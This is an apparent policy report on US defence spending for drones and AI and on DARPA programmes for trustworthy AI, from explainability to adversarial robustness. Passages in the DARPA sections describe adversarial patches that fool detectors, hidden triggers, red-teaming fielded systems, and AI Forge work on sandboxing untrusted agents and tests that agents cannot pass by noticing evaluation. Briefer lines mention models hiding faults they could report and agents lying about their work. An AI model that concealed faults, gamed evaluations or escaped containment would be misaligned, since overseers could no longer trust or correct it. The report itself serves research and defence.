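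The $350 billion package is in trouble. The House adopted a framework in July with only $60 billion for defence, and the Senate didn't vote on one before the November elections (Mesa, 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill*). Democrats, who oppose the increase, take over both chambers in January, and some Republican senators also oppose it. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said in November that the package was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, 2026, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*). Hegseth was still pressing for the full amount that month (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*).

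The annual bills would provide less. In June the House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) offered $1 billion for DAWG and $1.4 billion for a task force that defends against drones. The committee approved it 34 to 27, according to Ripon Advance's *House appropriators pass Calvert's FY 2027 defense spending bill* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* includes $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, of which an extra $3 billion is for DAWG. Neither bill had become law by late November.

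The Senate's $6.2 billion is only 8% of the $75 billion that Bloomberg Government counted for drones and defences against them. But an extra $3 billion would be 13 times DAWG's entire 2026 budget, so the office will probably grow enormously even if the Pentagon doesn't get most of the money it wants.

The Senate committee also argues that one-time funding undercuts the stable signals firms need before they invest in their own research and factories. This fits Draca's finding that larger procurement contracts were associated with more company research. If firms respond to the orders they expect over many years, a one-time $50 billion could attract less private research per dollar than a smaller sum provided every year.

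Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee object that the House bill lets Hegseth cut $1 billion from across the department on the assumption that AI tools will save that much.

### Why the totals differ

There are at least five large figures for the 2027 request. MeriTalk uses one that combines AI with joint command and control, the systems that link the armed services.

| Total | What it counts | Where it comes from |
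|---|---|---|
| $53.6 billion | Drone Dominance | Department of War |
| $54.6 billion | DAWG | Bloomberg Government |
| $58.5 billion | AI and joint command and control | MeriTalk |
| $75 billion | Drones and defences against them | Bloomberg Government |
| $102.5 billion | One-time money for AI and autonomy | Department of War |

These totals overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice. The Pentagon also calls Drone Dominance a multi-year investment, so comparing it with the 2026 request, which covers one year, makes the growth look faster than it would be.

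Labels make it hard to tell how much money goes to AI even within one total. The $13.4 billion for 2026 is spread over 348 budget lines, according to *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* (Sherman, 2025). An analysis found these lines by searching budget documents for "autonomy", "autonomous" and "remotely operated". A remotely operated drone may contain no AI, because a person can fly it. A search like this could also easily miss a program that uses machine learning to predict when a tank needs a new gearbox.

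The armed forces also buy most of their command software from operations and maintenance accounts, which pay for expenses such as training and repairs. Lackey (2026) explains in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that AI software therefore competes with flying hours for the same dollars. In June the White House requested $87.6 billion in emergency money, mostly because of the war with Iran, but the request had no dedicated line for AI software. Lackey's employer sells such software and would benefit from a dedicated line, as the article discloses, but the accounting point seems correct.

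The published totals therefore probably overstate the AI share of the drone budget and understate what the armed forces spend on AI for planning and office work. Nobody outside the government can say what is in the secret budget lines.

### Sorting the 2027 request

The one-time request for 2027 is the easiest to sort because the Pentagon published a short description of each part. The table below puts each part in one category according to its main purpose. "Capability" covers developing more capable AI and the computing power for it. "Adoption" covers buying systems, training people to use them and fitting AI into existing work. The other two categories, "reliability and testing" and "safety research", are for any part mainly devoted to those purposes.

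| Category | Parts of the request | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI infrastructure, software that lets drones work together, secret deterrence projects | $52.9 billion | 52% |
| Adoption | Drone purchases, operators and training, pace-setting projects | $21.7 billion | 21% |
| Mostly not AI | Drone logistics, defences against drones | $27.9 billion | 27% |
| Reliability and testing | No separate part | – | – |
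| Safety research | No separate part | – | – |

The split between capability and adoption depends almost entirely on where the $46 billion for infrastructure is counted. The Pentagon wants a "strategic training core", which sounds like a place to build models, but it also wants computers near its regional commands to run models. If the infrastructure is mainly used to run existing models, the money belongs under adoption, and capability's share falls from 52% to 7%.

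The blank for reliability certainly understates the spending. The $4.5 billion for drones that work together includes tests against real systems, and DAWG exists partly to run tests. If a quarter of that money paid for testing, that would be $1.1 billion, or about 1% of the whole request. The Pentagon also requested a separate $416 million for operational testing in 2026, according to Washington Technology's *How drone warfare fares in the 2026 budget* (2025), but that has to cover every kind of weapon. The individual services also run their own trials.

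The lack of any listed funding for safety research is harder to explain away. Some could be in the secret part of the budget, or in the ordinary research budget. But the Pentagon describes details such as leased sites and container platforms for drones in its overview, so it would probably have mentioned a large programme on what AI systems learn and why they misbehave. The request for science and technology is no more encouraging. MeriTalk puts it at $25.7 billion, barely half the request for AI infrastructure, and lists its main subjects as batteries, nuclear energy and defence against hypersonic missiles.

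Spending on adoption brings forward the date by which safety work has to be finished, even though buying a million drones does not make the AI inside them more capable. If a target recogniser has learned to look for trenches, the fault matters much more on a million drones than on a hundred, and engineers have less time to find it. On the readiness test, a budget can therefore be bad for safety even if hardly any of it goes to capabilities.

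### Defence money next to commercial money

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced AI contracts with several companies, each with a ceiling of $200 million. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, Fortune reported in December. Even if the Pentagon paid the full $200 million in one year, it would be a tiny part of that:

$200 million ÷ $50 billion = 0.4%

A ceiling is also only the most that a customer can spend, so the true share may be well below this.

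The Pentagon could become a bigger customer. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its 3 million staff access to commercial language models. If it paid OpenAI $20 a month for each of them, the contract would be worth $720 million a year, or 1.4% of OpenAI's revenue. That would be a good contract, but a company could lose it without changing its plans for the next model.

Robotics Press' *Pentagon's $54B Autonomous Warfare Bet* (2026) reports a ten-year, $20 billion contract for Lattice, Anduril's software for controlling drones and other systems. The source is thin, but if the figure is right, the contract averages $2 billion a year, ten times the July 2025 ceilings on a yearly basis. The contract belongs to a company that builds weapons, not to a frontier AI developer.

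According to a Chatham House paper, the largest technology companies signed contracts with the Pentagon worth an estimated $53 billion between 2018 and 2022, or about $10.6 billion a year. These contracts cover far more than AI. The same paper puts spending by the big American cloud companies on data centres, computing and other infrastructure at more than $300 billion in 2025 alone. If Congress approved the $46 billion for military AI infrastructure and the Pentagon spent it over five years, it would add $9.2 billion a year, or about 3% of the cloud companies' 2025 spending. The actual increase might be smaller, because the Pentagon would be competing with those companies for the same chips.

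Chaudhry (2025), in *AI-Military Integration Under President Trump*, estimates that defence gets 20 to 50 times as much US federal AI money as everything else combined, depending on the method. Chaudhry doesn't show the calculation, but even the lower figure would mean that about 95% of federal AI money is military. An American politician who wants to spend more on AI safety could therefore find far more existing AI money in the defence budget than in the civilian one.

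### Does revenue understate the military's influence?

A defence contract can benefit an AI company beyond the revenue it brings in. It may reassure other cautious buyers, such as banks and allied governments, that the company's products are secure. It also brings the company's executives into regular contact with officials who can affect export rules, power supplies and the treatment of competitors. A company might reasonably accept a small or even unprofitable contract for these reasons.

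The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 is probably the best evidence for this view. They disagreed about how the military could use the company's models, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. That label may make other companies that sell to the Pentagon wary of using Anthropic's products, so the government has more power over Anthropic than a $200 million contract suggests.

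But this is mainly power over the conditions of use. That doesn't mean the Pentagon can make frontier models arrive sooner, because the companies already have strong commercial reasons to build them as quickly as they can. Prestige and access might affect which company wins without much changing how fast the whole field moves. A large effect on general capabilities would be more plausible if the military supplied something companies can't easily buy.

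Data could be such a thing. Armies have recordings of real combat that no company could collect. These would be very useful for training a target recogniser, but much less useful for training a model that writes software or answers tax questions. Computing power is a more serious possibility, since a government that owned tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips could lend them to a favoured company. That would matter a good deal in a shortage, but Congress hasn't paid for the chips.

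The objection is strongest for specialised defence firms. Lackey points out that investors have put a great deal of money into American defence technology, but the sector still gets less than 1% of Pentagon contract dollars, and most of its firms need government contracts to earn a return. For them, the Pentagon decides what is worth building. Private defence investment exceeded $48 billion in 2025, according to Chatham House, much of it through large funding rounds for companies working on AI and autonomous drones. Investors did this largely because they expect military orders. Military demand therefore probably affects drone autonomy and target recognition several times more than an estimate based on contracts alone would show, but it probably has little effect on general-purpose models.

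### Europe and China

EU countries spent about €381 billion on defence in 2025, nearly double what they spent a decade earlier. Chatham House reports that a growing share is going to new technologies, including AI. The $13.4 billion for autonomy was about 1.3% of American defence spending for 2026, and the same share of EU defence spending would be nearly €5 billion. This is only a rough illustration, because European countries don't label their spending in the same way.

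Private money is growing faster in Europe, but from a low base. By some estimates, venture capital investment in dual-use AI in the EU rose by around 80% between 2024 and 2025. Investment in defence technology is still about three times as high in the United States as in all European NATO members combined. Several of Europe's most valuable young technology companies, such as Helsing in Germany and Tekever in Portugal, now work mainly on military AI. Defence money may have a larger effect in Europe than in the United States, because Europe has fewer rich commercial AI developers competing for researchers and capital. It would mostly bring European companies closer to the frontier of AI capabilities rather than advance that frontier.

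Ukraine's use of AI in drones suggests that wartime buyers want reliability as well as performance. Chatham House notes that the AI mostly helps pilots lock on to targets and get past Russian jamming. Making a drone work despite jamming is a kind of reliability engineering, though it does little to protect civilians near the target.

China's military AI budget isn't public. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021, from a sample of purchase records, that the Chinese armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The estimate is now very old, and it would miss secret purchases. Chatham House says that the United States and China together make up the largest share of the world's investment in defence technology, and that Beijing sees new domestic technology firms as vital to getting AI into its armed forces.

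Uncertainty on this scale could itself encourage racing. Chaudhry thinks that American policy on military AI probably influences the Chinese armed forces more than any other factor. If so, the $102.5 billion request may already have encouraged China to race, even if the Americans end up with $6 billion. Chinese planners have to allow for the possibility that Congress will approve the full amount, and may ask for more money in response.

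### What a small share would add to safety research

There doesn't seem to be a reliable current figure for world spending on AI safety research. Companies do much of the work and rarely report its cost separately, and the total would depend heavily on whether it included work on reliability. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that the world spent about $50 million in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, but the field has grown a lot since then. The table therefore uses three guesses for the current total and shows how much each would grow if defence ministries gave safety research 1% of a budget, for three different budgets.

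| Budget | 1% of it | If the world spends $200 million | If it spends $1 billion | If it spends $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate committee's drone money for 2027 ($6.2 billion) | $62 million | +31% | +6% | +1% |
| Autonomy request for 2026 ($13.4 billion) | $134 million | +67% | +13% | +3% |
| One-time request for 2027 ($102.5 billion) | $1.03 billion | +513% | +103% | +21% |

The bottom row is largely unrealistic, because Congress is unlikely to provide the money and the field couldn't absorb an extra $1 billion quickly without bidding up pay. The other rows are more plausible. If the field is still small, even 1% of an ordinary drone budget would make a noticeable difference.

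As in the example with 100 researchers, safety research keeps pace with capabilities if it gets the same share of the new money as it has of the old. If the world spends $1 billion on safety research and, using infrastructure spending as a crude measure, $300 billion on capabilities, then safety has 0.33% of the total. To keep pace, it would need 0.33% of any new defence money, or about $45 million of the 2026 request. But much of the $300 billion pays for serving customers. If only a third of it advances capabilities, safety would need about 1%, or $133 million.

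Either sum is tiny for the Pentagon. The money would most likely come from DARPA, the research agency that funded much early AI research. The House committee proposed $5.1 billion for DARPA in 2027, and $45 million would be less than 1% of that.

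## Defence research programmes on trustworthy AI

DARPA has funded research on trustworthy AI since at least 2017. Most of it concerns systems that fail at their assigned task, either on their own or because an enemy has tampered with them. In June 2026 DARPA launched AI Forge, which also covers systems that pursue unintended goals. AI Forge is the clearest sign so far that military money can fund safety research in the narrow sense, but by August it still had no projects under way.

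The table lists six earlier programmes.

| Programme | Years | Subject | Main kind of failure | Use for frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XAI | 2017–2021 | Explaining decisions to users | Failing at the task | Some ideas carried over |
| Assured Autonomy | 2018 to about 2022 | Vehicles that learn | Failing at the task | Little |
| GARD | 2020–2024 | Deceptive inputs | Enemy tampering | Some tools apply |
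| ASIMOV | Since 2024 | Ethical benchmarks | Breaking ethical norms | Possible |
| AIQ | Since 2024 | Guarantees about ability | Failing at the task | Direct |
| SABER | Since 2025 | Attacks on battlefield systems | Enemy tampering | Little |

### Explaining a decision

Gunning, Vorm and colleagues write in *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program* that DARPA began the Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme (XAI) to help users understand, trust and manage AI systems. If a target recogniser could highlight the parts of a picture it used, an operator might notice that it was relying on the trench instead of the truck. At the time, the most accurate methods were usually the hardest to explain, so DARPA expected researchers to face a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Researchers also had to learn what makes an explanation effective for the person reading it, according to Gunning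 and Aha in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*.

*Mitigating Belief Projection in Explainable Artificial Intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) reports a DARPA-funded experiment on whether explanations help people predict an image classifier's answers. Yang, Shafto and colleagues showed people pictures and asked which of two labels the classifier would choose. Some people got no help. Others saw examples chosen to show how the classifier sorted pictures, or heat maps of the parts that influenced it most. Without help, people assumed that the classifier would agree with them, so they missed its mistakes. Explanations improved their predictions. Heat maps helped people spot errors on familiar objects, while examples helped them predict the classifier's correct answers on unfamiliar ones.

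That would be useful to a drone operator, who needs to know when to ignore the software. But a choice between two labels is very simple to predict, and the user of a frontier model that works alone for hours has far more to keep track of.

XAI money also helped pay for research on the inner workings of neural networks. In *GAN Dissection* (2018), David Bau and colleagues at MIT studied a network that generates pictures of churches. They found units that were active where it drew trees, and when they switched those units off, the trees disappeared. Researchers who study language models now use the same basic test, changing something inside the model to see whether its behaviour changes. Defence money thus benefited general AI safety, although civilian funders also paid for the work, and it might well have happened without DARPA.

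XAI ended a year before ChatGPT came out. Language models can now explain their answers in fluent English, but the explanations may not match how the models reached those answers. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the research agenda for the new programme, warns that such explanations could lead people to trust a system too much. Researchers therefore have to solve much of XAI's problem again for the models that armies are buying now.

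### Vehicles that learn

HACMS had shown that mathematical proofs could protect a helicopter's ordinary software. DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme sought similar assurance for vehicles that contain neural networks. According to DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, existing methods relied on the assumption that a system stops changing once it enters service. The programme's researchers wanted evidence of safety that would stay valid as the system learned. The Assured Autonomy ToolsPortal describes how one team, from Collins Aerospace, Stanford and two other institutions, worked on proofs about neural networks and on run-time monitors, which are programs that check a network during operation and can intervene when it goes outside set limits.

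Boeing worked with the University of California, Berkeley, during the programme's 18-month first phase, as ExecutiveBiz's *Industry-University Research Teams Explore Autonomous Tech Safety Methods Under DARPA Program* reports. They tested an experimental aircraft that used a camera and a neural network to follow the centreline of a runway. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System with VerifAI* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) describes the experiment. In a flight simulator, software varied the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position, and searched for runs in which the aircraft strayed too far from the centreline. It found many, including some in which the aircraft left the runway. The researchers traced the causes and used their findings to retrain the network, which removed several kinds of failure and improved the steering overall.

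A similar search could expose a recogniser that had learned to look for trenches instead of trucks, if someone thought to show it trucks without trenches. This kind of search is less useful for a general-purpose agent, because nobody can define misuse of a company's files as exactly as distance from a painted line.

DARPA (2020) admitted in a progress report that formal safety assurances still lagged behind the technology. The programme's tests also made the vehicles better at their job, so some of this safety spending would also count as capabilities work.

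### Deceptive pictures and fielded weapons

In 2019 Jason Matheny, a former director of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, said that less than 1% of the money going into AI addressed its security vulnerabilities (Strout, 2019, *The 3 major security threats to AI*). IARPA had just started TrojAI, a programme in which teams tried to detect hidden triggers planted in neural networks and the civilian standards agency NIST ran the tests. DARPA's main response was GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), which began in 2020.

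Small changes to a picture can make a neural network detect something that isn't there. According to DARPA's *GARD*, defences against this usually worked only against the attack they were designed for, so the programme looked for ones that would work against whole classes of attack.

One of the programme's public results is APRICOT, a set of more than 1,000 photographs. Researchers at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, printed patches designed to make three object detectors report objects that weren't there. They photographed the patches in public places, varying the distance, angle and light, and measured how often the detectors were fooled. It was hard to make the patches work outside the laboratory, but some did, occasionally even against a detector they hadn't been designed for. The researchers also compared several ways of detecting the patches. Both a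 detector trained on artificial examples and software that looked for unusual parts of an image could flag many of them.

GARD's researchers also released Armory, a testbed that lets people repeat the same attacks on different defences, and improved the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences. DARPA (2021) acknowledged that the toolbox existed before the programme.

DefenseScoop reported in March 2024 that DARPA had given some of the tools to the Pentagon's AI office and planned to finish the programme that year. In 2025 DARPA asked for proposals for SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), which is building a "red team" to attack the military's own systems. The team will test ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years.

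DARPA started its SABER programme because AI security testing had fallen behind over the previous decade. According to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers had known since 2014 how to manipulate AI by controlling its inputs, but hadn't demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told DARPA's news service that nobody had a well-developed way to assess AI systems already in use. However much the safety budget had grown, it had not produced such a method before these systems were deployed.

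BAE Systems received $3.9 million for its part in SABER, according to Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). GovContractFinder's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists another award of $4.7 million. Both awards are much smaller than the $13.4 billion the Pentagon requested for autonomous systems in 2026.

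### Guarantees and ethics

Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), a programme introduced by DARPA (2024), applies most directly to language models. Its researchers are testing whether mathematics can predict what an AI system will be able to do and when it will fail. In its call for proposals, DARPA stated that no existing methods could guarantee such predictions.

According to GrantExec's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, the programme's researchers use open-source models, and their work covers three levels of ability: specific problems, classes of problems and natural classes of problems. In arithmetic, these might be adding 27 and 58, adding any two-digit numbers, and handling sums as people actually ask for them. DARPA's *AIQ* notes that a model may answer differently when someone rewords a question, a weakness that Rabanser and colleagues also tested in AI agents.

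SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025) records a DARPA award to the research institute SRI International in May 2025. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes the software company's $3.7 million contract to build an evaluation framework and run tests.

If AIQ's mathematics works, it would help civilian users at least as much as soldiers. It would also help AI companies build more capable models, since they would know in advance which changes were worth making. But a model that is guaranteed to be able to do something may still not do it. For example, it might hide a fault that it could report correctly. HigherGov's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* describes the programme's approach as assessing models "without access to internals". This makes such concealment harder to find.

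ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) focuses on a neglected group, the people near the target. Its researchers are designing benchmarks to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how well an autonomous system would handle it. For example, a tank beside a hospital might be a harder case than a tank alone in a field. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts that December. One, with CoVar, is worth $8 million, according to Military Aerospace's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*.

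This is some evidence against the theory that armies won't pay to protect outsiders. But adherence to the commander's intent is also central to DARPA's ASIMOV, and the programme only develops tests. Weapons testers would still have to use those tests, and someone would have to refuse a weapon that scored badly.

### AI Forge and unintended goals

DARPA runs AI Forge with the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of American university research, and with NIST's centre for AI standards. In January 2026 they held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and AI officials from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. The workshop produced a list of 15 research challenges in interpretability, control and resistance to attack.

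The agenda distinguishes two ways that a system can end up with the wrong goal. In goal misspecification, the training objective doesn't capture what people want. A drone rewarded for every truck it marks might learn to mark the same truck repeatedly. In goal misgeneralisation, a system behaves well in training but does something else in a new situation, as the recogniser does when a truck has no trench beside it. AI Forge's planners want models that can detect when a task is beyond their ability and request human help.

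They also want ways to contain an agent whose goals have already gone wrong. One challenge is to build a sandbox, an environment that limits what an agent can do, on the assumption that the agent can't be trusted. Another is to design tests that an agent can't pass merely by noticing that it is being tested. AI safety researchers care a great deal about these problems, and the military has borrowed some of their solutions. The non-profit Redwood Research did much to develop the approach of treating AI agents as potentially hostile, beginning with *AI Control* (2023).

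By a rough count, five of the 15 challenges deal mainly with systems whose goals or behaviour differ from what the operator intended. Another five deal with attackers, and the other five mostly with understanding and checking AI systems. This balance is much better than in any of the older programmes.

Some of the work could also speed up capabilities. One challenge covers systems that keep learning while in use. The agenda holds that the benefits of such learning outweigh its risks, and asks researchers to make it secure. If they succeed, armies will field more systems that change after testing, as risk compensation would predict. Another challenge concerns AI that carries out scientific research. Better ways to check its results would be good for safety but would also make it easier to train AI scientists.

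In the agenda, "control" means that a system reliably carries out human intent, usually that of an operator or commander. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 similarly gives priority to steerability. A model that obeys every order is safer for the army than one with goals of its own, but it does not protect a foreigner whom the commander has decided to harm. The research is still useful, because developers need to solve the same control problem before they can make a model follow any rule, including a rule against harming civilians.

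### A forum with 129 members and no results

AI Forge will fund university teams through a forum run by a non-profit. Each project can receive $750,000 to $3 million or more and last up to a year, according to *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, posted on the discussion site LessWrong. In August, the programme's manager explained in *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026) that AI companies will help select the projects and provide credits for using their models. Universities can rarely afford to use frontier models on this scale, so the credits may be worth more to them than the grants.

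The companies get benefits in return, including early use of the researchers' software and a chance to recruit them. They might steer the money towards problems they wanted to solve anyway. But they also know which problems are real, and they would have to use the solutions themselves.

DARPA received nearly 130 responses from universities. In August 2026, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* showed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. The forum has since posted a shorter list of nine challenges for its second cycle. GovSignals groups them under four headings, of which assurance is new. One of the new challenges is to keep control of AI systems that do research and development on their own.

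Marge's plan for six-month cycles is probably the programme's biggest weakness. Licklider's patient funding served AI better than the hurried demonstrations of the 1980s, and finding out why a network has its goals may take longer than a year. On the other hand, a five-year project might spend most of its time on an obsolete model. The challenges are also fairly broad, and resemble the middle course between open and specific competitions that looked promising in the results on Air Force awards.

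### How the money compares

If DARPA and its partners funded one project for each of the original 15 challenges, the grants would total $11 million to $45 million, or more if some projects exceeded $3 million. The top of that range happens to match the lower estimate of what safety research would need from the 2026 autonomy request to keep pace with capabilities. But only about a third of the challenges are about unintended goals, and NSF is paying for part of the programme.

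Whether safety appears to keep pace with capabilities depends heavily on which spending counts as safety. AI Forward, a wider DARPA initiative on trustworthy AI, had $310 million in the 2025 budget, according to the grant-advice company Granted. Safety would easily keep pace if all of that counted, but much of it pays for AI that works better, and only a small part seems to concern unintended goals.

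In Britain, civilian bodies provide most of the public money for alignment. The AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry, started the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 the total had passed £27 million, with OpenAI and Microsoft among the new contributors. AI Forge might spend about as much on a round of projects, but the Alignment Project's money all goes to alignment. British defence and intelligence agencies focus more on security. In 2024 the government gave £8.2 million to a new Laboratory for AI Security Research, whose partners include the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the defence ministry's research laboratory.

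American civilian agencies also test AI. In July 2026 NIST announced a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). A test is harder to game when models haven't seen its data before, but good performance is still weak evidence about a model's goals.

AI companies probably spend more on safety research than any of these programmes. A company with 50 safety researchers who each cost $1 million a year, including computing, would spend $50 million a year, more than the whole illustrative AI Forge round. Companies also do some of the leading research. In 2024 Anthropic found millions of features inside one of its Claude models. Features are patterns of activity that often match recognisable ideas.

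Marge told an audience in August that the market would not solve the military's problems by itself. This is convincing for models that have to run on classified networks or resist an enemy's attacks, but much less so for interpretability and control in general, because companies lose customers when their agents delete files or lie about their work. Defence money probably adds most where it brings in university researchers whom the companies wouldn't have hired.

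### What reaches civilian researchers

GARD has the best record of sharing. Anyone can download its testbed, photographs and training material. In an interview quoted by ClearanceJobs' *DARPA deploys cutting edge technology to shield military AI* (2024), DARPA's Matt Turek said the aim was to "raise defenses broadly". MeriTalk reported that the programme's manager compared this approach with cryptography, which improved by letting outsiders attack its methods. The Pentagon could still adapt the tools privately for its own systems.

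Other programmes have followed the same approach. DARPA required researchers on CLARA, a 2026 programme on high-assurance AI, to release all their software under an open licence. AI Forge's participants are supposed to share their results with each other, preferably under open licences, according to EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*. A commitment to share results within the forum would be weaker than a commitment to publish them, but it would at least include the frontier companies.

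SABER's results will be harder to share. A report on how to blind a particular drone is useful to an enemy, so the military will want to keep it secret, even if the same weakness affects a civilian delivery robot. Wartime secrecy orders on patents reduced later inventions, and keeping test results secret could slow AI safety in the same way. The problem extends beyond weapons. In August 2026 the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026).

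Some results are hard to apply elsewhere even when they are public. A bank can't use a benchmark built around a commander's orders to check whether its lending software is fair, and a proof about a steering network doesn't apply to a chatbot. General methods, such as searching for failures or switching off parts of a network, are much easier to reuse than the scores they produce.

Tools also need someone to maintain them after a programme ends. DARPA usually funds a project for a few years and then hopes another organisation will take it over. The Pentagon's AI office took some of GARD's tools, and IBM had already given the toolbox to a software foundation outside the military. Assured Autonomy's tools were meant for both commercial and defence use, according to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal. A carmaker or an army could adopt them, but only if its engineers have a reason to, such as a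 contract that requires the evidence.

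## What the Pentagon now requires, and what auditors find

The Pentagon has orders both to adopt AI quickly and to make sure it works. Officials have to report on their speed every month, and a board can waive rules that slow adoption. But the offices that check whether AI is dependable have lost staff or never filled their posts.

### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth sent senior officials a six-page AI strategy for the Department of War (2026). He called military AI a race and chose seven projects to set the pace. One develops AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to striking a target. Another is meant to turn intelligence into weapons within hours instead of years.

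Hegseth wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. He also ordered a Barrier Removal Board to meet monthly, with the power to waive any requirement not set by law. The board can't waive the realistic trials that Congress requires for major weapons before full production, but in principle it could waive MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's own system safety standard, for an AI project.

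It isn't clear whether Hegseth regards testing as an obstacle. He told officials to eliminate "blockers to" a list of things, including test and evaluation. Read literally, this means removing whatever slows testing, which could be good for safety. But the list ends with other policies that "inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests he thinks testing can be one of them.

His statement that the risks of slowness outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment" is also hard to interpret, because he doesn't define alignment. An AI researcher would take imperfect alignment to mean that a model might pursue goals its makers never intended. Hegseth may have meant something looser, such as a model that doesn't quite suit its users. The strategy covers both chatbots that draft supply forms and software that chooses targets. His claim is reasonable for the chatbots, since people will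 notice and correct most of their mistakes, but it is much harder to defend for the targeting software.

The Pentagon's AI office must rank projects by speed and impact, and future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps the mission. The strategy requires one benchmark for model behaviour, a measure of "objectivity" meant to keep out models with ideological tuning. In the multitask model, a buyer that rewards what it can easily measure gets less of everything else. A contractor who spends an extra month finding out that a tank recogniser has learned to look for trenches would do badly on speed. The strategy partly covers reliability, because measuring mission impact should at least expose a recogniser that keeps missing tanks.

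The best argument for Hegseth's approach is that an old model may be less dependable than a new one. He writes that models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day", and they have become much smarter, but Rabanser and colleagues found only a small improvement in reliability over two years of releases. Hegseth also wants AI systems built from replaceable parts. This has drawn less notice but may do more for safety, because it would let the armed forces remove a faulty model quickly without waiting for the original contractor.

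### What testers can learn in 30 days

A lawsuit over Anthropic's Claude revealed some details of how the Pentagon tests language models. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with people's answers and with an expected baseline. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests. It also can't update Claude like ordinary software. Each new model completely replaces the old one, so testers can't assume that earlier results still hold.

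Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of its tasks. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Testers need roughly 3/*p* trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*. For a limit of one failure in 1,000, that is about 3,000 trials, or 100 a day for 30 days. For a limit of one in a million, it is 100,000 a day over the same period. Testers could run that many trials on a language model if another program can mark the answers, but they couldn't fly a drone that often.

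The calculation also holds only if the trials resemble real use. A recogniser that had learned to detect trenches instead of trucks could pass three million trials if every truck in them stood beside a trench. Thirty days may be enough to test the reliability of office software, but it is very little time to find out what a network has learned. By comparison, the Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic as a company before letting it support secret projects.

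### NSPM-11

NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, requires the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to ensure that all the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, even outside the intended operating conditions. Controllability is the ability to monitor and correct a system. For example, a robust tank-recognition system would still find tanks in a sandstorm that nobody had planned for. If the system were controllable, an operator could notice that it was mistakenly marking empty trenches and stop it.

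Agencies must also give priority to research on these four qualities. This is the clearest instruction in either document to fund something like safety research, and the January strategy has no equivalent. But the White House did not specify an amount, and the research still depends on Congress for funding. Under the same memorandum, agencies must make the most advanced models available to staff "without delay".

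Many of the orders in the two documents have dates attached. The table converts the main ones into calendar dates.

| Order | Document | Due |
|---|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" terms in AI contracts | January strategy | 8 July 2026 |
| First demonstrations of the seven projects | January strategy | 9 July 2026 |
| New version of the directive on autonomous weapons | NSPM-11 | 3 September 2026 |
| Standard methods for testing AI | NSPM-11 | 3 October 2026 |
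| Joint strategy for managing AI risks | NSPM-11 | 3 October 2026 |

All these dates have passed. GAO's audit of 14 October still gave the January strategy as the most recent step in the Pentagon's guidance on responsible AI, which is weak evidence that nothing public had replaced it by then. Officials may still have finished the test methods on time without anyone outside the government knowing, because NSPM-11 only requires them to submit the methods for review, at a suitable level of secrecy, and to publish them where appropriate.

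*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, contains separate and fairly favourable assessments of the memorandum by two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz. Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the White House requires both speed and safeguards and sees no need to trade one for the other. He notes that the Biden administration sent frontier models to NIST for voluntary testing, while the new policy moves testing into the national security agencies and makes it a condition of the contract. But he warns that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it, and he wants Congress to pay for independent evaluation.

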